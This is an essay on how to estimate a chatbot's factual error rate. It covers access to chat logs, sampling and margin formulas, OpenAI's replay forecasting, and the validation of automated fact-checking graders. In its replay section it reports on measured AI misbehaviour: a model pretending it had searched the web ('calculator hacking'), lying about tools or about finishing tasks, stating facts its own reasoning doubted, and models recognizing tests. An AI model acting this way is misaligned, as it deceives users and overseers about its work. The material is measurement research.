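The largest known transfer of ChatGPT conversations to outsiders came from a lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted chat logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They asked for 120 million logs, but OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million and produced them in December 2025, according to *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026). The court reportedly called the sample unusable because it had so many redactions.

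Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and concealing search tools. The publishers say that OpenAI deleted billions of outputs despite a court order to preserve them, and that it already had a database of about 78 million anonymized conversations. OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites the protection of its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

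The case shows that a court can make a company hand over far more chats than an error estimate needs. But the publishers received the logs as evidence about copying, which doesn't give researchers a right to use them for anything else.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally limits a company's reuse of personal data to purposes compatible with the original one, unless the company has another legal basis such as consent. It treats scientific research as compatible if safeguards are in place. Using health details, which are common in chats, needs a further justification. None of these rules apply to truly anonymous data, so whether they cover a set of chats depends on what counts as anonymous.

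Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, as Anthropic summarizes them, set three tests. The data must not single out one person, match information about that person held elsewhere, or support a specific conclusion about an individual. An error count for thousands of users should pass all three, while a chat with its names removed can easily fail the first. Anthropic applied these tests to the results from its pilot and hired a team at Imperial College London to try to identify users. The team could not identify anyone in the two weeks it had.

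Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from very large online platforms and search engines. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, a first for a chatbot, and gave OpenAI four months to comply (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Researchers therefore cannot use Article 40 to get data from ChatGPT until about January 2027.

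*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the law offers two kinds of access. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request internal data to study "systemic risks", which include risks to elections and public health. Researchers studying false medical answers would have a good case for access, but those studying wrong film dates probably would not. Article 40(12) is open to more researchers but covers only publicly accessible data, so it excludes ordinary chats, which are private.

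It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. The designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many replies involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging, but they also see an argument that chat is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the law covers only search, researchers could get data on answers that use it but not on answers from the model's memory, where errors are likely to be more common. Google's AI Overviews are already covered, and the research group AlgorithmWatch is using Article 40(4) to study their effect on news sites.

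### How much outsiders should see

Companies' incentives are the first reason to widen access to conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say that competitive pressure discourages companies from releasing usage data even when doing so would serve the public. Anthropic concedes that labs' published analyses often answer the labs' own questions. Error rates are especially prone to this problem because a company that chooses the definition of an error, the sample and the grader can publish a flattering figure without stating anything false.

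The privacy case against sharing conversations is also strong. The Stanford group in Anthropic's pilot found that over half of the Claude conversations it studied involved handing consequential work to Claude, and that legal and financial questions were prominent among the requests for guidance. Errors do the most harm in these conversations, which are also the ones people would least like outsiders to read. Every additional copy can leak, and nobody can undo a leak. Careful access is also slow and resource-intensive, as Anthropic found in its pilot, even though the researchers saw only totals.

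Outsiders could estimate an error rate without access to most conversations. They could set the definition of an error and the grading instructions in advance, and the company could run the grader on a random sample on its own servers and publish the counts with a little noise added. A few vetted people could then read several hundred responses from users who had agreed to it, to measure how often the grader was wrong. This check would be imperfect because users who agree may differ from those who don't. The outsiders would also have to trust the company to draw the sample honestly, unless an independent auditor could watch the sampling.

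## Drawing a representative sample

ChatGPT alone writes billions of replies a week, so an analyst has to estimate the error rate from a sample of a few thousand. This works if the analyst picks the replies at random and knows how likely each one was to be picked. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the sampling frame. Write down the product, plans, languages, dates and settings it covers, and every kind of conversation it leaves out.
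2. Choose the unit to draw, which can be a turn (one user message and the reply to it), a whole conversation or a user.
3. Divide the frame into strata, which are groups, such as topics, that don't overlap and together cover everything.
4. Draw at random within each stratum and grade the responses.
5. Multiply each stratum's error rate by its share of the frame, and add up the results.

If W is a stratum's share and p is the error rate in its sample, the last step is

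estimated rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + W₃p₃ + …

Topics work well as strata, and the OpenAI and Harvard study *How People Use ChatGPT* provides a list that can be used. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Topic | Share of responses | Graded | With an error | Error rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 30% | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 0.60% |
| Seeking information | 25% | 2,000 | 80 | 4.0% | 1.00% |
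| Writing | 25% | 500 | 3 | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| Everything else | 20% | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 0.20% |

The estimate is 1.95%. Dividing all 108 errors by all 4,000 responses would give 2.7%, which is too high because half the sample came from the topic with the most errors. If the analyst wants the rate over fact-bearing responses, they must calculate each topic's share from those responses only.

Stratifying by topic barely improves the precision of the overall error rate when errors are rare in every topic. In this example, drawing the 4,000 responses in proportion to the topic shares would lower the variance by less than 1% compared with ignoring topics. Stratifying is more useful for estimating a separate error rate for each topic. If the mix of uses changes, the analyst can reweight these rates by the new topic shares without any new grading, as long as the rates within topics have stayed the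 same.

A model usually has to assign each conversation's topic, and it will mislabel some. These errors don't bias the estimate if the same labels are used both to calculate each topic's share and to draw the sample. Using published shares is riskier because another classifier may label the same conversations differently. Very fine strata also give less reliable numbers. OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* for Signals, its published usage statistics, warns that figures such as each US state's topic shares are based on small subsets and vary more.

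An analyst who wants a rate for a quarter should draw from all of its weeks. Williams and colleagues tracked the weekly rates of several kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) may explain part of this variation.

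### Heavy users and long conversations

Drawing responses at random gives each one the same chance of selection, so it suits a response-level error rate. But people who use the chatbot more contribute more responses. Suppose 90 people receive 10 responses a week each, and 10 people receive 200 each. The heavy users are 10% of the people but receive 69% of the responses. If 1% of their responses contain an error, against 3% for everyone else, the response-level rate is 1.6%, while the average person's own error rate is 2.8%. A company measuring its product's overall performance needs the response-level rate, but a typical user who took that rate as their own would underestimate how often they receive errors.

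Sampling conversations instead of messages gives less weight to each response in a long conversation. If the analyst picks a conversation at random and then one response from it, a response in a 50-turn conversation is one-fiftieth as likely to be picked as the response in a single-turn conversation. OpenAI has used both methods. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, Signals samples uniformly over messages, whereas *How People Use ChatGPT* took one message from each sampled conversation, and the reported shares differ somewhat as a result. An analyst who combines topic shares from one type of sample with error rates from the other would be mixing two populations.

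Weights can convert one kind of sample into another. To get a response-level rate from a sample with one response per user, the analyst counts each response in proportion to how many that user received. This makes the sample much less informative, because a few heavy users dominate the result. The usual approximation for the number of equally weighted responses that a weighted sample is worth is

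effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

For the 100 people above, it gives about 21. If the goal is the response-level rate, it's much better to draw turns from the start.

### How many responses to grade

For responses drawn independently, the number needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected error rate, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. For a 2% rate with a margin of half a percentage point, n = 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.005², or about 3,000. The formula doesn't include the number of responses in the frame, so a sample of 3,000 is as precise for a billion responses as for a million.

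| Expected error rate | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 0.5 points | Margin of 0.25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 750 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 5% | 1,800 | 7,300 | 29,000 |
| 10% | 3,500 | 14,000 | 55,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many responses. The sample size n includes only responses that belong in the total, so if half of all responses are fact-bearing, the analyst has to draw about 6,000 to get 3,000 of them.

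Because errors cluster within conversations, the fourth response from a conversation adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the standard approximation:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

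B is the number of responses per conversation, and ρ (rho) is the within-conversation correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between conversations. With four responses per conversation and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9. The analyst then needs 1.9 × 3,000, or about 5,700 responses, from some 1,430 conversations. Taking one response from each of 3,000 conversations would give the same precision with only 3,000 verdicts, but the grader would have to read the background of about twice as many conversations. Which option takes less work depends on how long the conversations are.

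The 0.3 is an assumption. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when language models name individual people, measured a similar correlation of 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt. The design effect was therefore 5.90, so 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. Because the study measured a different outcome on repeated answers to the same prompt, its result doesn't show how strongly factual errors cluster in real conversations. An analyst should estimate ρ from a graded pilot sample before settling on a sample size.

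After grading, there is no need to assume a correlation at all. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that calculates the margin from the data:

clustered standard error = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, s is 1 for a response with an error and 0 for one without, and s̄ is the average of s. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses from the same conversation. If errors tend to occur in the same conversations, the sum is positive and the margin widens. If the responses in each conversation are either all right or all wrong, each conversation counts as a single observation.

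Clustering also occurs within users, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. Even a weak correlation matters when each person supplies many responses. With 30 responses per user and a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.9. When a sample includes several conversations from each user, the analyst should therefore treat the user as the cluster.

The usual "plus or minus" margin is also unreliable for small groups. If one response out of 50 contains an error, the textbook formula gives a range from −1.9% to 5.9%, even though an error rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Anglin recommends, gives 0.4% to 10.5%. The same problem occurs near 100%. In Anglin's simulations with small samples and rates in that range, textbook 95% intervals sometimes contained the true value 60% of the time or less.

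### Zero errors and rare errors

Even when a sample contains no errors, the true error rate may be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent responses is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 error-free responses, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) and gives 299 as the exact number of responses needed for a 1% rate.

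The rule of three assumes that responses are independent. With a design effect of 1.9, 300 responses in which the grader found no errors are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit on the error rate rises to 1.9%. The rule also assumes that the grader would have caught any error.

How much can be learned from a test that finds no errors depends on the error rates being compared. Kaur gives two examples for a test with 520 prompts. Finding no errors is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3. Kaur was writing about harmful outputs, but the arithmetic is the same for errors such as a wrong dose of a medicine, so a few hundred correct answers provide almost no evidence about an error that occurs once in a thousand responses.

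For rare, severe errors the analyst can oversample the places where they are likely to occur, then use the strata weights to undo the distortion. Suppose questions about medicine doses make up 0.5% of responses. A plain random sample of 3,000 would include about 15 of them. The analyst instead draws 1,500 dose responses and 1,500 others, and finds 30 severe errors in the dose responses (2%) and 3 in the others (0.2%). The overall rate of severe errors is

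0.005 × 2% + 0.995 × 0.2% = 0.21%

Without the weights, 33 errors in 3,000 responses would suggest 1.1%, five times too high.

This sample gives a good estimate of the error rate for doses, 2% with a margin of about 0.7 points, but a less precise overall estimate than a plain sample would. It contains only half as many non-dose responses as a plain sample, and each error among them counts 199 times as much as an error among the dose responses. Oversampling improves the overall estimate when the chosen group contains most of the severe errors. If severe errors occurred in 0.1% of all responses, and an automatic filter that flagged 2% of traffic caught 80% of them, splitting the 3,000 evenly between flagged and unflagged responses would cut the standard error from 0.058 to 0.038 points.

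Conversations that users flag as wrong could form one group in the sample. To estimate a general error rate from OpenAI's rates for flagged conversations, an analyst would also need to know what share of traffic is flagged and have a sample of unflagged conversations.

### What exclusions do to the result

A random sample represents only the frame. If a share m of the traffic lies outside it, the true rate is

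true rate = (1 − m) × rate inside the frame + m × rate outside it

and the estimate misses by m times the difference between the two rates. Suppose the frame leaves out 30% of responses, and the error rate is 2% inside and 4% outside. The true rate is 2.6%. With 1.3 million independent responses the sampling margin would be only 0.02 points, but the estimate would still be 0.6 points too low. Drawing more responses from the same frame can't fix this.

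The June 2026 study by Williams and colleagues covered 1.3 million conversations and shows that even a careful company study can have many exclusions. The study did not measure a factual error rate, so the last column of the table gives informed guesses about how each exclusion would affect one.

| Left out | What the sample loses | Likely effect on a factual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Users who opted out of model improvement | People who guard their privacy, perhaps with more sensitive questions | Unclear |
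| Temporary Chats | Questions people don't want kept in their history | Unclear, though errors there may do more harm |
| Enterprise and API traffic (the API lets other companies' software use the models) | Work inside companies, and chatbots built on OpenAI's models | None if the rate is for consumer ChatGPT only, otherwise unclear |
| Chats with attached files | Summaries of documents and readings of photos | Too low, if models often misread files |
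| Models other than the GPT-5-series Thinking models | Replies from the fast models | Probably too low |

Restricting the sample to Thinking models may matter most for factual accuracy. The fast GPT-5 model made more errors on SimpleQA than the reasoning model, and ordinary users get many of their replies from fast models. The team acknowledges that its estimates best represent the filtered traffic it sampled.

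An analyst who can't sample responses outside the frame can still calculate bounds on the true error rate. If exclusions cover 5% of responses and the rate inside the frame is 2%, the true rate must lie between 1.9% (if no excluded response contains an error) and 6.9% (if every excluded response contains one). Few people would believe the upper extreme. If the analyst assumes that excluded responses are at most three times as likely as included ones to contain an error, the upper limit falls to 2.2%. Readers can do this calculation only if the company publishes the share of traffic that each exclusion removes.

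People delete chats for a reason, so deleted chats may differ from the ones they keep. This issue came up in the New York Times copyright case. Hoping to escape the order to preserve its data, OpenAI offered to sample millions of conversations confidentially to find out whether those marked for deletion contained disproportionate evidence of people evading paywalls. The news outlets replied that the plan would not produce statistically reliable results (Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI chat sampling plan not statistically reliable, news outlets tell US court*). Signals excludes deleted conversations, along with those of under-18s and banned accounts.

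### Replaying old conversations with a new model

To measure errors in a product that people already use, an analyst can sample its real responses. A model that nobody has used yet has no real responses, so OpenAI forecasts its behavior through replay. The team takes the opening of a past conversation and has the new model write the next reply. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard everything after it.
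2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Freeze the grading instructions for every kind of misbehavior, then measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

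The team tracked 20 categories of misbehavior across four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For the disallowed-content categories, such as hate speech, OpenAI already had another method, called Challenging Prompts, which uses real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases the real rate of a disallowed category changed at least 1.5-fold from one release to the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%), which is close to chance. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the gap narrowed when smaller changes were included, with Replay right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Still, this is direct evidence that prompts chosen for difficulty are a poor guide to ordinary use.

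Replay was less reliable at predicting the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 15 or 7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

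Such a miss can occur because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because people send the new model different messages from the ones they sent the old model. To separate the two causes, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Any gap between that replay and GPT-5.4's real rates had to come from the environment. The team then compared that replay with one of GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations, where only the prompts differed. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect they had generated the replies through different software from the live product's, and say they have since fixed this.

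Replay also failed an important test. Before looking at the outcomes for GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered the hypothesis that replay would beat the simplest forecast, that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. Replay did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if replay were no better than the simple forecast, a result at least this good would occur by chance about two-thirds of the time.

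Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes a forecast of "no change" hard to improve on. Replay was closer than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much. If a company already measures its error rate every month, last month's figure may be as good a forecast as replay when the next model is only slightly different. Replay is more promising for a big change, such as the drop in factual errors that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Luna.

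### Using replay to measure factual errors

These results don't show that replay can forecast factual errors. The 20 categories cover disallowed content and misaligned actions, such as lying about a tool or about having finished a task. The "Fabricated Facts" category counts only replies that present something as true after the model's own written reasoning has indicated that it isn't, so an honest mistake about a tax deadline would not count. Replay also forecast this category badly. It predicted 127 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 322. Repeating GPT-5.2's rate would have been closer, at 268.

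OpenAI says the method could apply to any property of a deployed model. Factual errors would be easier to measure in one respect, because they are much more common than the behaviors OpenAI studied, but harder in others. OpenAI does not expect the method to work for behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it needed hundreds of thousands of conversations to measure most of its categories. Measuring an error rate of 2% would take only a few thousand.

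Unlike a grader looking for hate speech, the grader would have to check claims against outside sources. The analyst would also have to include chats with attachments and replies from the fast models, and decide what date to use when judging whether each answer is correct. If a user asked in March who the health minister was, the correct answer is whoever held the post in March, but a replay in June with live web search may return a different name.

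Web search is the most serious obstacle. Replay's largest error was on a behavior that involves the browser tool, and factual accuracy depends heavily on search. If search is faulty during replay, the estimated error rate could be very inaccurate even with perfect prompts.

OpenAI has made progress on a related problem for coding agents by having another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model could consult the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services, a second model asked to pick out the real run chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance. But a realistic search result can still be false. If the imitating model invents a web page with the wrong opening hours, the chatbot will repeat them, and the grader will record an error that the real product might not have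 made. Stored copies of real pages would be safer.

Replay also covers only the next reply. The earlier messages in the conversation are a user's reactions to the old model, and the user never responds to the new one. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments that simulated several turns. This limit may matter less for their categories than for factual errors, which users often discover by asking a follow-up question. A replayed sample can therefore be used to estimate a response-level error rate, but not a conversation-level one.

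Realistic prompts are useful for measuring any kind of error because models often recognize tests and may behave differently in them. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from real use or an evaluation, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests.

### Replay with public conversations

Outsiders without access to ChatGPT's private traffic can instead replay WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues tested how much less accurate the resulting forecasts are. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the resulting rates with the models' real rates in ChatGPT. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations.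 They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An average error of 2.44-fold is large for estimating a rate. If it applied to factual errors, the true rate behind an estimate of 5% could be 2% or 12%. There is also reason to expect a larger error. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, reports much less accurate forecasts for six categories that the researchers associate with agents and tools. These include the categories closest to factual accuracy, which are fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and lying about tools.

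WildChat's prompts are part of the problem. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. An outsider could reduce the mismatch by weighting WildChat's topics to match ChatGPT's current topic shares, using the formula at the start of this section. That would correct for too much creative writing, but not for differences within a topic, such as between a health question from 2023 and one from today, which may include a photo of a rash.

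OpenAI generated the WildChat replies in its test with its full safety and sampling software. Outsiders using the API would also have to guess ChatGPT's system prompt, search settings and memory, and the environment was the largest source of error even for OpenAI.

Comparing models is a more realistic use of public replay, because every model faces the same prompts and some of the distortions cancel out. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing alignment, their ranking was almost identical to Petri's (a rank correlation of 0.97). The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed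 the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. An outside group could run the same comparison for factual errors with a judge from a company that has no model in the ranking.

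## Deciding which answers are false

Once the analyst has a sample, a grader has to find the errors in it. Language-model graders follow roughly the same four steps. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes and died in Paris in 1934. Her life is an inspiration to us all."

1. Split the response into claims. The first sentence contains five: where and when Curie was born, how many Nobel Prizes she won, and where and when she died.
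2. Drop anything that nobody can check. The second sentence is an opinion, so it goes.
3. Search for evidence about each remaining claim.
4. Mark each claim true, false or unsure. Curie died at a sanatorium in the French Alps, so "died in Paris" is false. The other four claims are true.

### Checking claim by claim

*FActScore* (2023) introduced a method that breaks long answers into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. The score is the share of these facts that a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports. The score ignores omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less.

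*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes two successors to FActScore, whose way of extracting facts works only for biographies. SAFE extends the method to other subjects, rewrites vague references such as "he", and drops claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret each one.

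Checking claims one at a time can miss an error in how they are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that mixes the life of an American football figure with that of a swimmer. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the paragraph gets a perfect FActScore, even though the person it describes never existed.

One of the graders in the GPT-5 system card avoids some of this problem by checking claims alongside the whole response. OpenAI ran it on prompts from public benchmarks and published its instructions. First, the o3 model lists the response's factual claims, skipping fiction and repeats, and writes each as a sentence that makes sense on its own. Then another instance of o3 receives the claims in batches of ten, along with the original prompt and response. It runs up to three web searches per claim and marks each claim true,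 false or unsure, with links to the evidence. A claim that is wrong only because the first step garbled it doesn't count as an error.

The first step also leaves out claims that aren't relevant to the prompt. That suits a benchmark better than an estimate of the everyday error rate, because irrelevant false claims also misinform users.

### What 75% agreement means

OpenAI used a grading model with web access to estimate the 4.5% claim-level error rate it published for gpt-5-thinking on realistic prompts. To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted, and their verdicts matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did.

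This is some evidence that the grader catches false claims that a human checker would miss. It doesn't show the grader's sensitivity (the share of errors it flags) or its specificity (the share of correct claims it passes). Imagine a test in which half the claims are false. One grader catches half of the false claims and never flags a true one. Another catches every false claim but also flags half of the true ones. Both are right 75% of the time. On traffic where 4% of claims are false, the measured error rate would be 2% with the first grader and 52% with the second.

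OpenAI's results rule out a grader like the second one. If the grader flagged only 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims, it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 4.5% of the true ones. Its specificity on those claims must therefore be at least about 95%, but its sensitivity could still be almost anything.

The results also suggest that people did not judge a random sample of production claims. The grader flagged so few of gpt-5-thinking's claims that, if people had disagreed with it on 25% of a random sample, most of the disagreements would have been over claims that the grader passed and people called false. OpenAI describes roughly the opposite pattern. The test set probably contained far more flagged claims than ordinary traffic does, or came from a much weaker model.

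The validation also couldn't reveal claims that the grader failed to extract, or errors that both the grader and the human missed. OpenAI doesn't report how many disagreements were resolved in the grader's favor. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses the same kind of grader for GPT-5.2 and reports rates below 1% in five fields, including law and tax, but gives no new figure for agreement with humans. At rates that low, even a few false flags per thousand claims would substantially inflate the result.

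### Independent tests of graders

Graders that check long answers often miss errors. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared several of these graders on FaStFact-Bench, a set of answers in which people had labelled each claim as supported or unsupported.

| Grader | Unsupported claims caught | Web searches per answer |
|---|---|---|
| EAVer (a small model trained for the job) | 64% | 3 |
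| VeriFastScore (a faster version of VeriScore) | 64% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without search | 58% | 0 |
| FActScore | 53% | 36 |
| VeriScore | 50% | 19 |
| GPT-4.1, without search | 39% | 0 |
| SAFE | 34% | 107 |

Every grader in the table missed more than a third of the unsupported claims. More searching didn't reliably help, since SAFE searched the most and caught the least. (The search counts are averages over this test and a second one.)

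Amatya and colleagues found a different weakness in VeriScore. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. One likely reason is that VeriScore treats a true claim as unsupported if its search finds nothing to back it up.

VeriScore looks too lenient in one test and too strict in the other. The results aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different answers and the second used equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims. Neither test gives a sensitivity or specificity that an analyst could safely apply to ChatGPT.

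A grader's results also depend on how it is set up. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points. When they ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted the same list of claims both times for fewer than half of them. An analyst therefore has to measure the grader's mistakes with the same model, instructions and search tool that will grade the full sample.

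A grader's strictness can also change with the task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), leading models from three companies and a group of physicians scored the same medical responses against the same rubrics. GPT-5 was the most generous of the three models on one set of cases, but on another its scores averaged 59%, while the physicians' averaged 74%. Raising all of GPT-5's scores to correct for its strictness on the second set would have made its scores on the first set worse.

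### The cardiology audit

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked every error that a grader reported. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. The grader, a smaller and cheaper model called GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and compared each with passages from the guidelines. Over three runs of four search set-ups, it flagged claims 606 times.

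| What the audit found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline (a true hallucination) | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline (a verifier error) | 235 | 39% |
| Another source supports the claim, and the guideline doesn't directly contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

A practising internist confirmed the hallucination labels. An analyst who counted every flag as a hallucination would have reported about twice as many as the grader really found. The share of justified flags depends partly on whether outdated answers count as errors, as they should for users. If they do, some of the 37 version mismatches were justified flags, and the share could be as high as 53%. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 606 flags cover only 160 distinct claims, 59 of which were true hallucinations.

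The grader missed errors too. The internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict and found five wrong. One gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. The 100 included extra claims that a second model had disputed. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims (3.2%) were wrong.

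These numbers allow a rough estimate of the grader's quality:

- Sensitivity: 284 ÷ (284 + 452) = 39%
- Specificity: 13,822 ÷ (13,822 + 322) = 98%

The grader flagged 4.1% of these claims, and the estimated true error rate is 4.9%. The two rates are close only because the 322 unjustified flags offset most of the 452 missed errors. The grader's sensitivity is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for the number of missed errors is 95 to 963, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 75% down to 23%.

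A single run of the check caught 36% to 41% of the 59 confirmed hallucinations, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. GPT-5.4, a stronger model used as a second judge, rejected 82% of the true hallucinations but also 48% of the claims that the first grader had flagged by mistake. Human checkers should still start with the accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed, because 27% of those were wrong, compared with 2% of the other accepted claims.

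### When human experts disagree

An analyst measures a grader's mistakes against human verdicts, which are also imperfect. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), pairs of physicians agreed on whether an answer was correct 80% to 89% of the time, depending on which model had written it. Some of that agreement is luck. If two people each call 90% of answers wrong at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

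κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The physicians' average kappa was 0.61. The two researchers who labelled claims for Amatya and colleagues agreed 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines such disagreements in a larger dataset of 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether a chatbot's response met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict individual physicians were explain almost none of this, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement. Most of the criteria concerned what a good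 response should do, so physicians might agree more often on plain facts. Still, the effect of missing context is a good reason to show human checkers the whole conversation instead of an isolated claim.

Careless human labels do the most damage when errors are rare. Suppose 40 of 1,000 responses are wrong, and a human checker catches all of them but also mislabels 2% of the correct ones. The checker will mark 59 responses as wrong, 19 of them by mistake. A perfect grader would pass those 19 and appear to miss about a third of all errors. A second person should therefore recheck every response the first checker marked as wrong, ideally without seeing the verdict of either the first checker or the grader.

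### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If the analyst knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, a formula can recover the true error rate from the flagged one. Epidemiologists have used it since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Flags come from two places, the wrong responses that the grader catches and the correct responses that it flags by mistake:

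flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate + specificity − 1 = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and dividing gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 40 of 1,000 responses are wrong, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97.

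| | Wrong responses | Correct responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 29 | 61 |
| Passed | 8 | 931 | 939 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The measured error rate with this grader is 6.1%, about 1.5 times the true rate. The correction gives (0.061 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.031 ÷ 0.77, or 4.0%.

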